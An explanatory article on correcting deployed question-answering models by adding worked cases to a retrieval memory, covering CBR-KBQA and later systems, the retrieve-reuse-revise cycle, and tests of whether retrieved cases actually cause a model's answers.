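# Correcting a question-answering model by adding cases to its memory

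## The problem of a deployed model that answers wrongly

A question-answering model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Millions of people use such models, which make mistakes. In late May 2025, journalists at the Finnish public broadcaster Yle and its Dutch counterpart NOS asked several popular assistants, "Who is the Pope?" ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis, and Copilot's reply also gave the date of his death. Francis had died on 21 April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

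The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers about the news. They found significant accuracy problems in a fifth of the answers, and outdated information was among the most common faults. Newer models still have this fault. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff of the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and the chatbots still sometimes presented outdated information as current. Full Fact (2026) also asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation both before and after the charity had published its own articles on the subject. So somebody has to get the right answer into the system, even when it is already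 public.

An operator who learns of a wrong answer has two broad options. The operator can train the model further on examples that contain the right answer until it produces that answer unaided, or leave the model unchanged and change what it looks up. A case memory uses the second approach. It is a searchable collection of cases, each a question stored with its solution, that the model consults whenever it answers. In what researchers call a point fix, the operator corrects a mistake by adding a case that shows the right solution, and the model should then answer the next similar question correctly.

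### What training changes and what a lookup changes

A neural network computes its output by multiplying and adding numbers. Some of these numbers encode the input. The others stay the same from one question to the next, and these are the network's weights; a large language model has billions of them. Training sets their values. A training program feeds the network an example, measures the error $L$ of the output, and moves each weight $w$ a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

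$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. In fine-tuning, the operator takes a trained model and runs the same procedure again on new examples. The model uses a single set of weights for every question, including those unrelated to the correction.

A lookup leaves the weights where they are, but it needs some way to find the stored entries that resemble a new question. Matching words will not do. "Who is the Pope?" and "Who leads the Catholic Church?" mean nearly the same and have hardly a word in common. Systems therefore convert each question into an embedding, a list of numbers (typically several hundred) that a neural network produces. The developers train that network so that questions of a similar kind receive similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in space and measure the likeness of two questions by the angle between their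 arrows, usually with the cosine similarity

$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Suppose, to keep the sums small, that embeddings had only two numbers. A new question at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 against a stored question at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against one at (1, 0), so the stored question at (0.8, 0.6) would be its nearest neighbour. A nearest-neighbour search does this for the whole collection and returns the *k* entries with the highest scores. The component that carries out the search is the retriever. To add an entry, one computes one more embedding and puts it in the index.

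Researchers call the knowledge in a model's weights parametric and the knowledge in its stored examples nonparametric. A model with a case memory has both, because it still needs trained weights to read and use the examples that the retriever returns.

### Knowledge bases and logical forms

Much of the research on case memories concerns answering questions from a knowledge base, a database of entities (such as people, places and institutions) joined by relations. Each fact links two entities, as in "Jamaica, *language spoken*, Jamaican English". *Case-Based Reasoning for Natural Language Queries over Knowledge Bases* (Das, Zaheer and colleagues, 2021) uses Freebase, which holds more than 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. Even with that many facts, most questions people ask can't be answered from a single fact. To say which languages people speak in the country where a singer was born,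 a system has to follow one relation from the singer to the country and another from the country to its languages.

A database cannot execute an English sentence. It executes a logical form, which is the same question written in a formal query language such as SPARQL. For "What do Jamaican people speak?" the logical form looks roughly like this, with readable names in place of Freebase's codes:

```
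SELECT ?x WHERE { Jamaica languages_spoken ?x }
```

The term `?x` is a blank, and the database returns every entity that fits it. The hard part for the model is finding the right relation for the English question, because Freebase has thousands of relations and the question may not contain any of their names.

Answers can go wrong here in two places, and a stored case does not help equally with both. If the model picks the wrong relation, a case that pairs a similar question with the correct logical form shows it which relation to use. If the logical form is correct and the database still lists Francis as pope, no better query will help, and someone has to update the database. (A case can also pair a question with an answer in plain words, and then the case itself carries the fact.)

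### Case-based reasoning

The idea of answering new questions from solved ones is older than today's language models. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, a survey whose account of the process became the classic one, trace it to Roger Schank's work on dynamic memory. Schank's 1982 theory made reminding central to problem solving and learning: a new situation brings an earlier one to mind, and the memory of such episodes changes as new ones come in. Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a physician who, while examining a patient, remembers another from two weeks before and reuses that diagnosis and treatment. They assume the patients resembled each other in important symptoms, not hair colour. This assumption matters because the method depends on which similarities the search responds to.

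CYRUS, arguably the first case-based reasoner, was itself a question-answering system. Janet Kolodner built it in Schank's group at Yale and described it in 1983. It held information about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. CYRUS grouped cases under headings by what they had in common, and distinguished the cases within a heading by the features in which they differed. When two cases were filed in the same place, the program made a more specific heading for them. A case could be filed under every feature that set it apart, so the index was liable to grow very quickly as cases were added. Kolodner limited this growth by allowing only a small vocabulary of features.

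Aamodt and Plaza reduce all such systems to a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. The system retrieves the most similar case or cases and reuses their contents to propose a solution to the new problem. It revises the proposal by testing it, in the world or with a teacher's evaluation, and repairing it if it fails. Finally, it retains what is likely to be useful later by storing the solved problem as a new case or modifying existing cases. The system learns as a by-product of solving problems, and a new case is available as soon as it is in the memory. Aamodt and Plaza say it is usually easier to learn by keeping a concrete experience than by generalising from it, and training a network amounts to generalising from examples.

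In a point fix, a person performs the retain step. A user or an administrator notices a wrong answer, works out the right solution (acting as the teacher in the revise step), and adds the question and its solution to the memory. Retrieval and reuse remain automatic, so nobody checks whether the system finds the new case and uses it correctly the next time a similar question arrives.

Early case-based reasoning systems used symbolic methods to judge similarity and adapt old solutions. Both tasks proved difficult, but neural networks later made them more tractable. *A Simple Approach to Case-Based Reasoning in Knowledge Bases* (Das, Godbole and colleagues, 2020) brought the approach to knowledge bases with a method that needs no training. To find a missing fact about an entity, the method looks up similar entities that have the fact, collects the chains of relations that lead from each of them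 to its answer, and follows the same chains from the new entity. The 2021 system, CBR-KBQA, accepts questions in English and writes logical forms. Das and colleagues used it to argue for point fixes as an alternative to fine-tuning. In the abstract of a 2022 talk at Stanford, *Nonparametric Contextual Reasoning for Question Answering over Knowledge Bases*, Das presented the ability to correct a deep model's wrong predictions without retraining as a step towards production-ready systems.

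### Solved questions and documents

Current assistants already look things up, mostly in documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches the web or a private collection, places the passages it finds beside the question, and has the model write an answer from both. Such a system can fail because of its documents or because of how the model reads them. The EBU and BBC study includes examples of both. Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 when it reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Gemini had a White House page that correctly described the US tariffs on Canada and Mexico as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking, but it wrote that the tariffs fell on goods "including fentanyl-related items".

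A case memory stores worked examples instead of passages. If someone asks, "What do Peruvian people speak?", a document retriever would search for a text about Peru. A case retriever might return "What do Jamaican people speak?" and its logical form, which contain no information about Peru but do include the relation `languages_spoken`. The reuse module, the model that reads the new question together with the retrieved cases, can copy that relation into a new query with Peru in Jamaica's place, and the knowledge base then supplies the languages. Das and colleagues draw the same contrast between their system and RAG. They also contrast it with a simpler design that finds the nearest stored question and returns its answer unchanged. That design works if the memory already contains the question or a paraphrase of it, but it couldn't use the case about Jamaica to answer the question about Peru.

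The effect of a correction depends on what the store contains. A new document about Peru supplies facts about Peru, whereas a new case about Jamaica can change the answers for every country in the database if the model uses the case as intended.

### The argument for storing corrections

Das and colleagues made most of the following argument for CBR-KBQA, though not in numbered steps. It applies to any question-answering model with a case memory.

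1. An answer depends on the cases that the retriever found for it, so reading them shows what went wrong. An administrator can open the list and see, for instance, that none of the cases contains the relation that the question called for. Billions of weights offer no such list to read.

2. The retriever will find a suitable new case, and the reuse module will use it. Both halves have to hold. A case that never turns up in the search has no effect, and neither does one that turns up and leaves the output as it was.

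3. The change reaches the questions it should and no others. The questions whose answers ought to change make up the scope of the correction. After a correction about the pope, "Who leads the Catholic Church?" should get a new answer, while "Who was pope in 2015?" should keep its old one.

4. Fine-tuning on the same correction damages other answers. Networks that train on new material can lose what they could do before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, and a model that has just learned one fact may then fail on questions that it used to answer correctly.

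5. Storing corrections therefore compares well with training on them, in accuracy and in cost. Accuracy here takes in the corrected questions and all the rest. On cost, the comparison is between encoding a few questions for the index and running a training procedure that Das and colleagues call time-consuming and impractical for systems in production.

6. All this holds as corrections accumulate. Das and colleagues do not state this premise, but anyone who adopts the method for a deployed system relies on it. Such a system may gather thousands of corrections over the years, from different people. Some will contradict each other and some will go out of date, and they all compete for the limited number of places among the cases that the model reads before it answers.

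## How a question-answering model with a case memory works

CBR-KBQA, the system on which Das and colleagues demonstrated point fixes, works in three steps. The retriever finds similar cases, the reuse module uses them to write a SPARQL query, and a revise step replaces relations that do not fit the knowledge base. The memory starts as the training set, which pairs each question with a correct query.

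Before any of these run, a separate program called the entity linker identifies the entities in the question and attaches their Freebase codes, so that "What do Jamaican people speak?" reaches the model with the code `m.03_r3` after "Jamaican". The linker makes many mistakes. On WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), a benchmark of 4,737 questions from an older collection of Google search suggestions called WebQuestions, 76% of the entities it picked were correct, and it found 82% of those it should have found. These mistakes matter because a case that supplies the right relation is of little use if the query starts from the wrong entity.

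### Retrieve

The retriever uses RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model, to turn each question into an embedding, then ranks the stored questions by their cosine similarity to the new one. It encodes each question separately, so the system can compute the stored questions' embeddings in advance.

An untrained retriever is likely to match questions by the names in them. For "Who is Justin Bieber's brother?", the useful case is "Who is Rihanna's brother?", because its logical form contains the right relation. "Who is Justin Bieber's father?" shares more words with the question but has the wrong relation. Das and colleagues therefore trained the retriever with entity names randomly replaced by a blank about half the time on most of their data. *CBR-iKB* (Thai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2022) describes a later system that blanks out every name. For example, "In what country is Amsterdam"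 retrieved "What country is Vatican city in" when the name was hidden, but when it was visible, the top results were "What do people go to Amsterdam for" and a question about Amsterdam, Ohio.

Hiding names doesn't teach the retriever which questions need the same relations. Nobody had labelled pairs of questions as similar, so Das and colleagues took the labels from the logical forms. They gave each pair of training questions a weight $w_{i,j}$, the F1 overlap between the two sets of relations, which is twice the number of shared relations divided by the sizes of the two sets added together. A question about the colours of the university that someone attended needs {education, colours}. A question about where someone studied needs only {education}. The overlap is

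$$w = \frac{2 \times 1}{2 + 1} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Two questions with the same relations get a weight of 1, and two with none in common get 0. The weights enter the training loss, which adds up over the questions in a small batch:

$$L = -\sum_{i,j} w_{i,j} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{q}_i, \mathbf{q}_j))}{\sum_{j} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{q}_i, \mathbf{q}_j))}$$

The fraction is question $j$'s share of question $i$'s total similarity. The loss is large when a heavily weighted pair has a small share, so training moves questions that share relations closer together and the rest further apart.

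This example uses invented cases and numbers to show how the retrieval and the loss work. The new question is "Who is Justin Bieber's brother?", its embedding is (0.8, 0.6), and the memory holds three cases.

| Stored question | Relation in its logical form | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Rihanna's brother? | sibling | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Who is Justin Bieber's father? | parent | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |
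| What currency does Peru use? | currency | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

Every arrow has length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products of their coordinates: 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.94 for the first case. With *k* = 1 the retriever returns the question about Rihanna. With *k* = 2 it also returns the one about Bieber's father, which the reuse module has to ignore. If these three were the comparison questions during training, only the first would have a weight above zero. Its share would be 0.44, and the loss would be −ln 0.44, or 0.82. Turning the arrow for the question about Bieber's father to a right angle with the new question's arrow would raise that share to 0.56 and cut the loss to 0.58.

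Das and colleagues measured the retriever by the share of relations in the correct query that appear in at least one retrieved case. On WebQSP, RoBERTa scored 86.6% without this training and 90.4% with it. Even after training, the reuse module could not have copied almost one in ten of the needed relations from the retrieved cases.

### Reuse

The reuse module's input is a single string containing the new question, then each retrieved question with its logical form. SPARQL queries are long, and the standard networks of the time, such as BART and T5, could process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). These networks compare every token with every other, so their memory use grows with the square of the input length. Das and colleagues used BigBird, which compares most tokens only with their neighbours and a few with the whole text. Its memory use grows in proportion to the input length,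 which made room for *k* = 20 cases. BigBird is an encoder-decoder network, in which the encoder processes the input and the decoder generates the query token by token.

For a question $q$ with retrieved cases $D_q$ and correct logical form $\ell_q$, the training loss is

$$L = L_{CE}(f(q, D_q), \ell_q) + \lambda_T \, \mathrm{KLD}(\sigma, \sigma')$$

Here $f$ is the network. The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the network gives a high probability to each token of the correct query. The second compares two sets of probabilities for the next token: $\sigma$, which the network produces when it sees the cases, and $\sigma'$, which it produces from the question alone. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

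$$\mathrm{KLD}(\sigma, \sigma') = \sum_t \sigma(t) \log \frac{\sigma(t)}{\sigma'(t)}$$

and it is zero when the two agree. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that only two relations are possible, that the network rates them equally likely from the question alone, and that the cases shift the odds to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Das and colleagues set $\lambda_T$ to 1, which adds the full amount to the loss.

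The term discourages the network from writing a query very different from the one it would write without the cases. This helped on ordinary test questions, as accuracy on WebQSP fell from 69.9% to 68.1% when Das and colleagues left the term out. But it works against corrections, because when an operator adds a case to fix an error, the query the network would write unaided is wrong and the new case has to change it. The term acts only during training and does not prevent such changes. In the added-case experiments, the model did copy relations it had never seen.

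### Revise

Even a good set of retrieved cases may contain a relation that is similar to the right one but wrong. If a user asks for the brother of a character in a novel, the model will probably retrieve questions about real people, and the logical forms for those questions use `person.siblings`. Freebase stores the brothers of fictional characters under `fictional_character.siblings`, so a query with `person.siblings` is valid SPARQL but returns no results.

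The revise step checks whether the entity has an edge in the knowledge base for each relation in the draft query. If an edge is missing, the step replaces the relation with the most similar one among the edges the entity does have. It measures similarity with embeddings from TransE, a method that learns a vector for every entity and relation, so that the vector for Jamaica plus the vector for *language spoken* is close to the vector for Jamaican English. In one published example, the question was when Kaley Cuoco joined the series *Charmed*. The draft query used a relation that treated the actress as a television character, and the revise step replaced it with the relation for an actor's roles.

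The step raises accuracy on WebQSP only slightly, from 69.43% to 70.00%, a gain of about nine of the 1,639 test questions. When Das and colleagues used RoBERTa to compare the names of the relations instead, accuracy rose by only 0.06 points. The step doesn't correct a query that fits the database but misreads the question. If the user asks for Bieber's brother and the reuse module writes "father", the query goes through unchanged because Freebase lists a father for Bieber. A point fix for this kind of mistake depends entirely on retrieval and reuse.

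### Scores against a larger model

Das and colleagues compared CBR-KBQA mainly with T5-11B, a general pretrained network with 11 billion weights, fine-tuned on the same kind of question-query pairs. CBR-KBQA is at least ten times smaller. Each score is the percentage of questions for which the system's list of answers exactly matched the correct list.

| Benchmark | Questions | CBR-KBQA | T5-11B |
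|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | Up to two relations in a chain | 69.9 | 56.5 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Up to four relations in a chain | 67.1 | 52.4 |
| CFQ | New combinations of familiar parts | 78.1 | 67.7 |

These results are dated, and even in 2021 they did not isolate the effect of the case memory. CBR-KBQA tended to answer the yes-or-no questions in CFQ with a list of entities, so Das and colleagues added a hand-written rule that turned such lists into "yes" or "no". On ComplexWebQuestions, adding only the revise step raised T5-11B's score to 55.6. Most of the lead on WebQSP did not come from the cases, since the same reuse module scored 67.2 when trained without any.

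Questions that combine relations in ways absent from the training set show more clearly what the cases contribute, because the model has to combine relations from different cases. Neither CBR-KBQA nor T5-11B answered these questions reliably, but CBR-KBQA did better on both datasets. It correctly answered 270 of the 639 such questions in the ComplexWebQuestions test set, compared with 205 for T5-11B, and 3,886 of the 6,541 in CFQ, compared with 3,351.

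### Cases without logical forms

Every case in CBR-KBQA needs a correct SPARQL query, and people who can write those are expensive. A year later, Das, Godbole and colleagues (2022) presented CBR-SUBG in *Knowledge Base Question Answering by Case-based Reasoning over Subgraphs*. This system needs only questions and their answers, so it has to infer how each answer follows from its question.

For the question "Who plays MJ in Spiderman: No Way Home?", the retriever, which compares questions with the names hidden, returns "Who plays Joker in Dark Knight?" and its answer, Heath Ledger. CBR-SUBG then searches the knowledge base for paths that lead from the film or the character to Ledger. One path runs from the Joker along *played by*, and another runs from the film along *cast*. The model follows the same sequences of relations from MJ and *No Way Home*, and keeps all the edges it crosses as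 a small graph, the "subgraph" in its name. Some paths reach the answer only by coincidence. Das and colleagues give the example of a path from *Dark Knight* to its director, to the director's wife, and then to her friend Heath Ledger. The corresponding path from *No Way Home* ends at somebody who has nothing to do with MJ.

To pick the answer out of the small graph, CBR-SUBG uses a graph neural network. Each entity starts with a list of ones and zeros that records which kinds of relation leave it, together with its distance from the entities in the question. In each layer of the network, every entity's vector takes in the vectors of its neighbours, until it describes the entity's surroundings. An actor who plays a character in a film then has much the same vector whichever film it is. The system returns the entity whose vector is most similar to those of the answers in the retrieved cases,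 and here that is Zendaya. The training loss for a question $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{a \in A_i} \exp\left(\sum_{j} \mathrm{sim}(a, A_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{x \in V_i} \exp\left(\sum_{j} \mathrm{sim}(x, A_j)/\tau\right)}$$

where $A_i$ is the set of correct answers, $V_i$ is every entity in the question's graph, $j$ runs over the retrieved cases with their answers $A_j$, and $\tau$ is a constant that sharpens or flattens the comparison. The loss falls as the correct answers come to resemble the old answers more than anything else in the graph does.

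To test whether this works better than storing the patterns in a model's weights, Das and colleagues generated artificial graphs with 200 patterns of relations and about five training examples of each. CBR-SUBG ranked all the right answers above every other candidate in 85.7% of the test cases. A similar graph network that did store the patterns in its weights reached 72.7%, after much longer training.

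Retrieving more cases did not always help. On WebQSP, CBR-SUBG's top answer was right for 69.1% of questions with one retrieved case, 72.1% with five and 69.1% with twenty. Das and colleagues attribute the decline to the size of the training set, which has only a few relevant questions to retrieve, so the remaining cases are irrelevant. On the same benchmark, CBR-KBQA kept improving up to twenty cases. Its reuse module was apparently better at ignoring irrelevant cases, perhaps because its input included their wording and logical forms.

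CBR-iKB also works from questions and answers, and was designed for knowledge bases with missing facts. Like the 2020 method of Das and colleagues, it follows chains of relations taken from similar cases. For each training question, Thai and colleagues stored the chains on all the shortest paths from the question's entity to its answer. For a new question, each retrieved chain adds to the scores of the entities it leads to. A step in a chain gets full credit if its fact is in the knowledge base. If the fact is missing, the step can still get partial credit, either from a model that estimates which missing facts are likely or from a Wikipedia sentence that appears to state the relation. The entity with the highest score becomes the answer, so one broken chain need not make the answer wrong.

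Unlike CBR-KBQA, which revises its queries, CBR-iKB revises its memory. Thai and colleagues scored each chain by how accurately it recovered the answers to its own question and to similar set-aside questions, then discarded the chains with low scores. This raised accuracy from 98.3% to 100% on three-step questions about films with half the knowledge base deleted. It did not help on WebQSP, and they suspect that 250 set-aside questions were too few to check the chains against.

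CBR-iKB was also tested on a harder version of WebQSP, with facts that the correct chain needed deleted for about half the questions. It still answered 70.0% of the questions correctly, while TransferNet, the best earlier system, answered 47.7%. Part of this gap comes from the Wikipedia text, which TransferNet did not have. CBR-iKB scored 61.7% without that text.

### General language models as the reuse module

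CBR-KBQA's reuse module had to learn to copy from cases. Today's general language models can do so without any further training, if a program puts the retrieved cases into the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) defines it as

$$\hat{y}_q = \arg\max_{y} P_\theta(y \mid C_q, x_q)$$

The model, with fixed weights $\theta$, returns the output $y$ to which it assigns the highest probability given the new question $x_q$ and the retrieved examples $C_q$. This is the same as CBR-KBQA's reuse step, except for the loss. The input length limit that led Das and colleagues to use BigBird has almost disappeared, since GPT-5.2, a 2025 model, can read 400,000 tokens.

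*CBR-to-SQL* (Nguyen, Moen and Marttinen, 2026) uses GPT-4o to carry out the classic steps. The system answers questions about hospital records by writing database queries in SQL. It first masks each drug or diagnosis in a question, replacing it with the place in the database where such items are stored. It then retrieves the five most similar masked questions and has GPT-4o draft a query from them. In a second stage, it looks up the actual names and corrects the draft. On MIMICSQL, a benchmark with deliberate typos and loose medical terms, 89.4% of its queries returned the right result, compared with 86.0% for a simpler version that retrieves unmasked examples and writes the query in one step.

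Nearly all of this depended on the second stage. Without it, accuracy fell to 78.6%. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the second stage but stopped masking the questions, accuracy fell only to 88.9%. Revision mattered far more here than in CBR-KBQA because it has more to correct. The masked examples don't include names, so GPT-4o has to guess how the database spells them.

The SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics runs a public chat service of this kind, which answers questions from databases of proteins, genes and cell lines. Its designers, Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, describe it in *SPARQL-LLM* (2025). A language model splits the user's question into simpler ones. For each of these, the system retrieves the 20 most similar examples from a collection of question-query pairs. People wrote or checked more than 1,000 of these pairs by hand. The system also retrieves descriptions of the relevant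 parts of the database. It puts all this into one prompt, from which the model writes a SPARQL query. A checking program compares the query with the database's structure and sends any errors back to the model, which usually produces a working query within three attempts.

Smeros and colleagues found that the examples were the most important component, ahead of the database descriptions and the checker. Their benefit levelled off after about ten examples and depended on how complex they were. On DBpedia, a general knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia, the system did best with examples about as complex as the test queries, which are mostly short. On a private company's database, where a language model had written most of the examples, the more complex ones lowered the score, probably because more of them were faulty.

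SPARQL-LLM came first of eight entries in the 2026 edition of TEXT2SPARQL, a competition for such systems. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes made for the competition, neither of which required training. The team added the previous year's test questions and their queries to the memory and switched the language model to GPT-5.2. On English questions about DBpedia, SPARQL-LLM had an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.61 for the runner-up, ARUQULA. F1 here measures the overlap between the returned and the correct answers. ARUQULA ran on GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the added examples.

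In ARUQULA and several other entries, the language model works as an agent, exploring the knowledge base step by step until it can write the query. *GRASP* (2025) describes a design that relies on this exploration alone, without example queries or fine-tuning. It scored 0.33 on the same questions with GPT-5.4-mini. Unlike a system that only copies from cases, an agent can find a relation that no stored case contains. But it may need dozens of searches to find the same relation again for every new question.

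These newer retrievers mostly rank examples with general-purpose embeddings, and *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* cautions that similarity of wording or meaning may not reflect how useful an example is for the answer. CBR-KBQA's retriever, by contrast, was trained using the relations that questions share. A general model also uses its own knowledge in the reuse step. Leaving out the description of DBpedia's structure hardly affected SPARQL-LLM, and Smeros and colleagues infer that the language model had already learned part of it. So with a well-known database, a correct relation in the output may have come from a retrieved case or from the model's weights.

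## Whether the retrieved cases explain the answer

The argument for storing corrections starts from the premise that the retrieved cases show what went wrong with an answer. But a list of cases can be read as making three claims: that the system retrieved them, that they resemble the answer (for example, by containing the same relation), and, most strongly, that they caused it, so the model would have answered differently given other cases. The search log shows which cases the system retrieved, and anyone can check the resemblance by reading them. Neither shows that the model used the cases, and an explanation is faithful only if it names what produced the answer.

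For the question about what Peruvian people speak, the retrieved list contains the case about Jamaica and the new query contains `languages_spoken`, but the model may have taken that relation from its weights instead of the case. An administrator could not tell which from the list and the query, because they would be the same either way.

The same problem arises when a model cites documents. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the model had the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it, the citation is correct, but it is unfaithful if the model took the answer from its weights and found the page afterwards.

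### Removing or replacing a case

The administrator can test what the case about Jamaica contributed by deleting it, leaving everything else unchanged, and asking the question again. This compares $f(q, D_q)$, the reuse module's output with all the retrieved cases, with $f(q, D_q \setminus \{c\})$, its output without the deleted case $c$. If the query changes, the case made a difference. If it stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the relation may have come from the weights or from one of the other 19 cases. Deleting every case that contains the relation distinguishes between these two sources.

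Changing a retrieved case is often more informative than deleting it. Suppose the administrator keeps the question about Jamaica but changes the relation in its logical form from languages to currency. If the model then queries the database for Peru's currency when asked about Peru's languages, it is copying the relation from the case.

Researchers have tested how language models use labelled examples to sort texts into categories. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) summarises the earlier results, which are mixed. Randomising the examples' labels sometimes made little difference, suggesting that the models hardly used them. But models could also learn new labelling schemes from examples, and they lost accuracy when the examples had wrong labels.

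*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives an example of the deletion test. One passage states that Mara Lin founded a museum, and another that she was born in Bellhaven. With both passages, two systems correctly gave Bellhaven as the founder's birthplace. Without the second passage, one of them still answered "Bellhaven" and cited the passage about the museum. Across a larger set of edits that changed or removed the relevant facts, the better system responded properly 69% of the time, compared with 92% when the edit only reworded the text and the answer should have stayed the same.

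The test can also determine which memories a model receives. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much each stored memory improves the answer and keeps only those with a positive and stable effect. The method selected far fewer harmful memories than methods such as similarity search. Its drawback is that every estimate requires extra runs of the model.

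### How much CBR-KBQA depends on its cases

Das and colleagues varied the number of retrieved cases on WebQSP.

| Retrieved cases | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67.20 |
| 1 | 68.45 |
| 10 | 69.23 |
| 20 | 69.98 |

Retrieving twenty cases added 2.78 points, or about 46 of the 1,639 test questions, and a single case gave nearly half of that gain. On ComplexWebQuestions the gain was only 1.3 points. A network of the same design could produce about as many correct answers from its weights alone, so most of the correct answers did not need retrieved cases.

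This is not quite the deletion test, because the score for zero cases comes from a separate network that Das and colleagues trained without cases. The network trained with cases may have come to rely on them for queries that the other network had to memorize. A net gain of 46 answers might also mean that the cases corrected 146 and spoiled 100. Running the finished CBR-KBQA on every question, once with its cases and once without them, would settle this. The network can run both ways, since its training loss already compares its outputs with and without cases.

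The correction experiments come closer to testing whether the retrieved cases explain the answer. When no stored case contained a certain relation, CBR-KBQA answered none of the questions that required it. Das and colleagues then added cases with that relation, without changing the weights, and the system answered most of those questions. The added cases clearly caused the answers, though they supplied only part of each query. The network copies the entity from the question, and the cases hardly affect how well it does this. CBR-KBQA correctly copied 86.8% of the entities that were absent from training, compared with 84.9% for a network without cases.

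The retrieved cases explain much of the answer when the question requires something the network never learned, but perhaps very little when the question is familiar, and the list of cases looks the same either way.

### Predictions computed from the neighbours

Some systems compute the prediction from the neighbours, so the neighbours certainly caused it. The clearest examples are classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of labels.

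In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each test example, they looked up the training examples that BERT represented most similarly. BERT doesn't consult these neighbours when it makes a prediction, so finding them shows only that they resemble the test example. To test whether the neighbours mattered in training, the researchers removed the 10% of the 1,666 training examples that turned up most often as neighbours and retrained BERT. Its performance fell by 4.6% on average, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number at random. Frequent neighbours matter more than other examples, but the experiment doesn't show that a particular neighbour caused a particular prediction.

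The neighbours were still useful. BERT wrongly classified a statement that a man's feet were not touching the ground as contradicting a description of a man in a white and orange shirt jumping into the air. The nearest training examples were all contradictions that mentioned colours, which suggested that BERT had learned to associate colour words with contradiction. A separate method, which highlights the words that most affect a prediction, confirmed this. Someone debugging a case memory could likewise use the retrieved cases to form a guess and a second method to check it.

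When BERT was unsure, Rajani and colleagues let the neighbours decide. Each neighbour $i$ votes for its own label with the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-d_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j/T)}$$

where $d_i$ is its distance from the new example, $j$ runs over all the neighbours, and $T$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Su, Li and Lease, in *Wrapper Boxes*, hand every prediction over to a simple method of this kind. They keep the trained network's internal representation of each text but replace its final step, for instance with a vote among the nearest training examples. Across three networks and two tasks, the vote's accuracy was within 1% of the network's own. The neighbours' labels are all that the vote counts, so nobody needs an experiment to show that they affected the result. The explanation covers only the vote, however. The original network may predict something else, for reasons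 that remain unknown.

Even with this guarantee, a prediction may not depend on any single example. Su and colleagues searched for sets of training examples whose removal would reverse a prediction. They always found such a set for the nearest-neighbour vote, but its median size was 211 examples for detecting toxic language and 77.5 for comparing sentences. When a neighbour is removed, the next nearest takes its place and often has the same label.

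A question-answering system can guarantee that its answer depends on the retrieved cases only by giving up some ability to adapt them. A system that returns the nearest stored answer unchanged depends entirely on its case, but it cannot adapt a case about Jamaica to a question about Peru. CBR-SUBG offers a partial guarantee. It chooses the entity most similar to the answers in the retrieved cases, so those answers enter the calculation directly, but trained weights determine what counts as similar. CBR-KBQA and the newer systems built on general language models offer no guarantee, because their reuse modules can ignore any case.

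### When a retrieved text contradicts the weights

Whether a model uses its input is easiest to see when the input contradicts the answer the model would otherwise have given. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and most point fixes create one.

Most measurements of such conflicts use documents. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 short factual questions, first alone and then with a false sentence added, such as one that named the wrong director for a film. In another condition, the model gave its own answer before receiving the false sentence. In an experiment with 100 questions, the prompt included an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

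| Model | Correct with no document (%) | Followed the false sentence (%) | Followed it after answering first (%) | Followed it when told to use own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

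All five models followed the false sentence every time they were told to answer only from the document. The prompt's wording had a larger effect than anything else Jeripity Venkata varied. An operator can therefore make a model more likely to follow a correction by telling it to rely on the retrieved cases, but the same instruction also makes it more likely to follow wrong cases.

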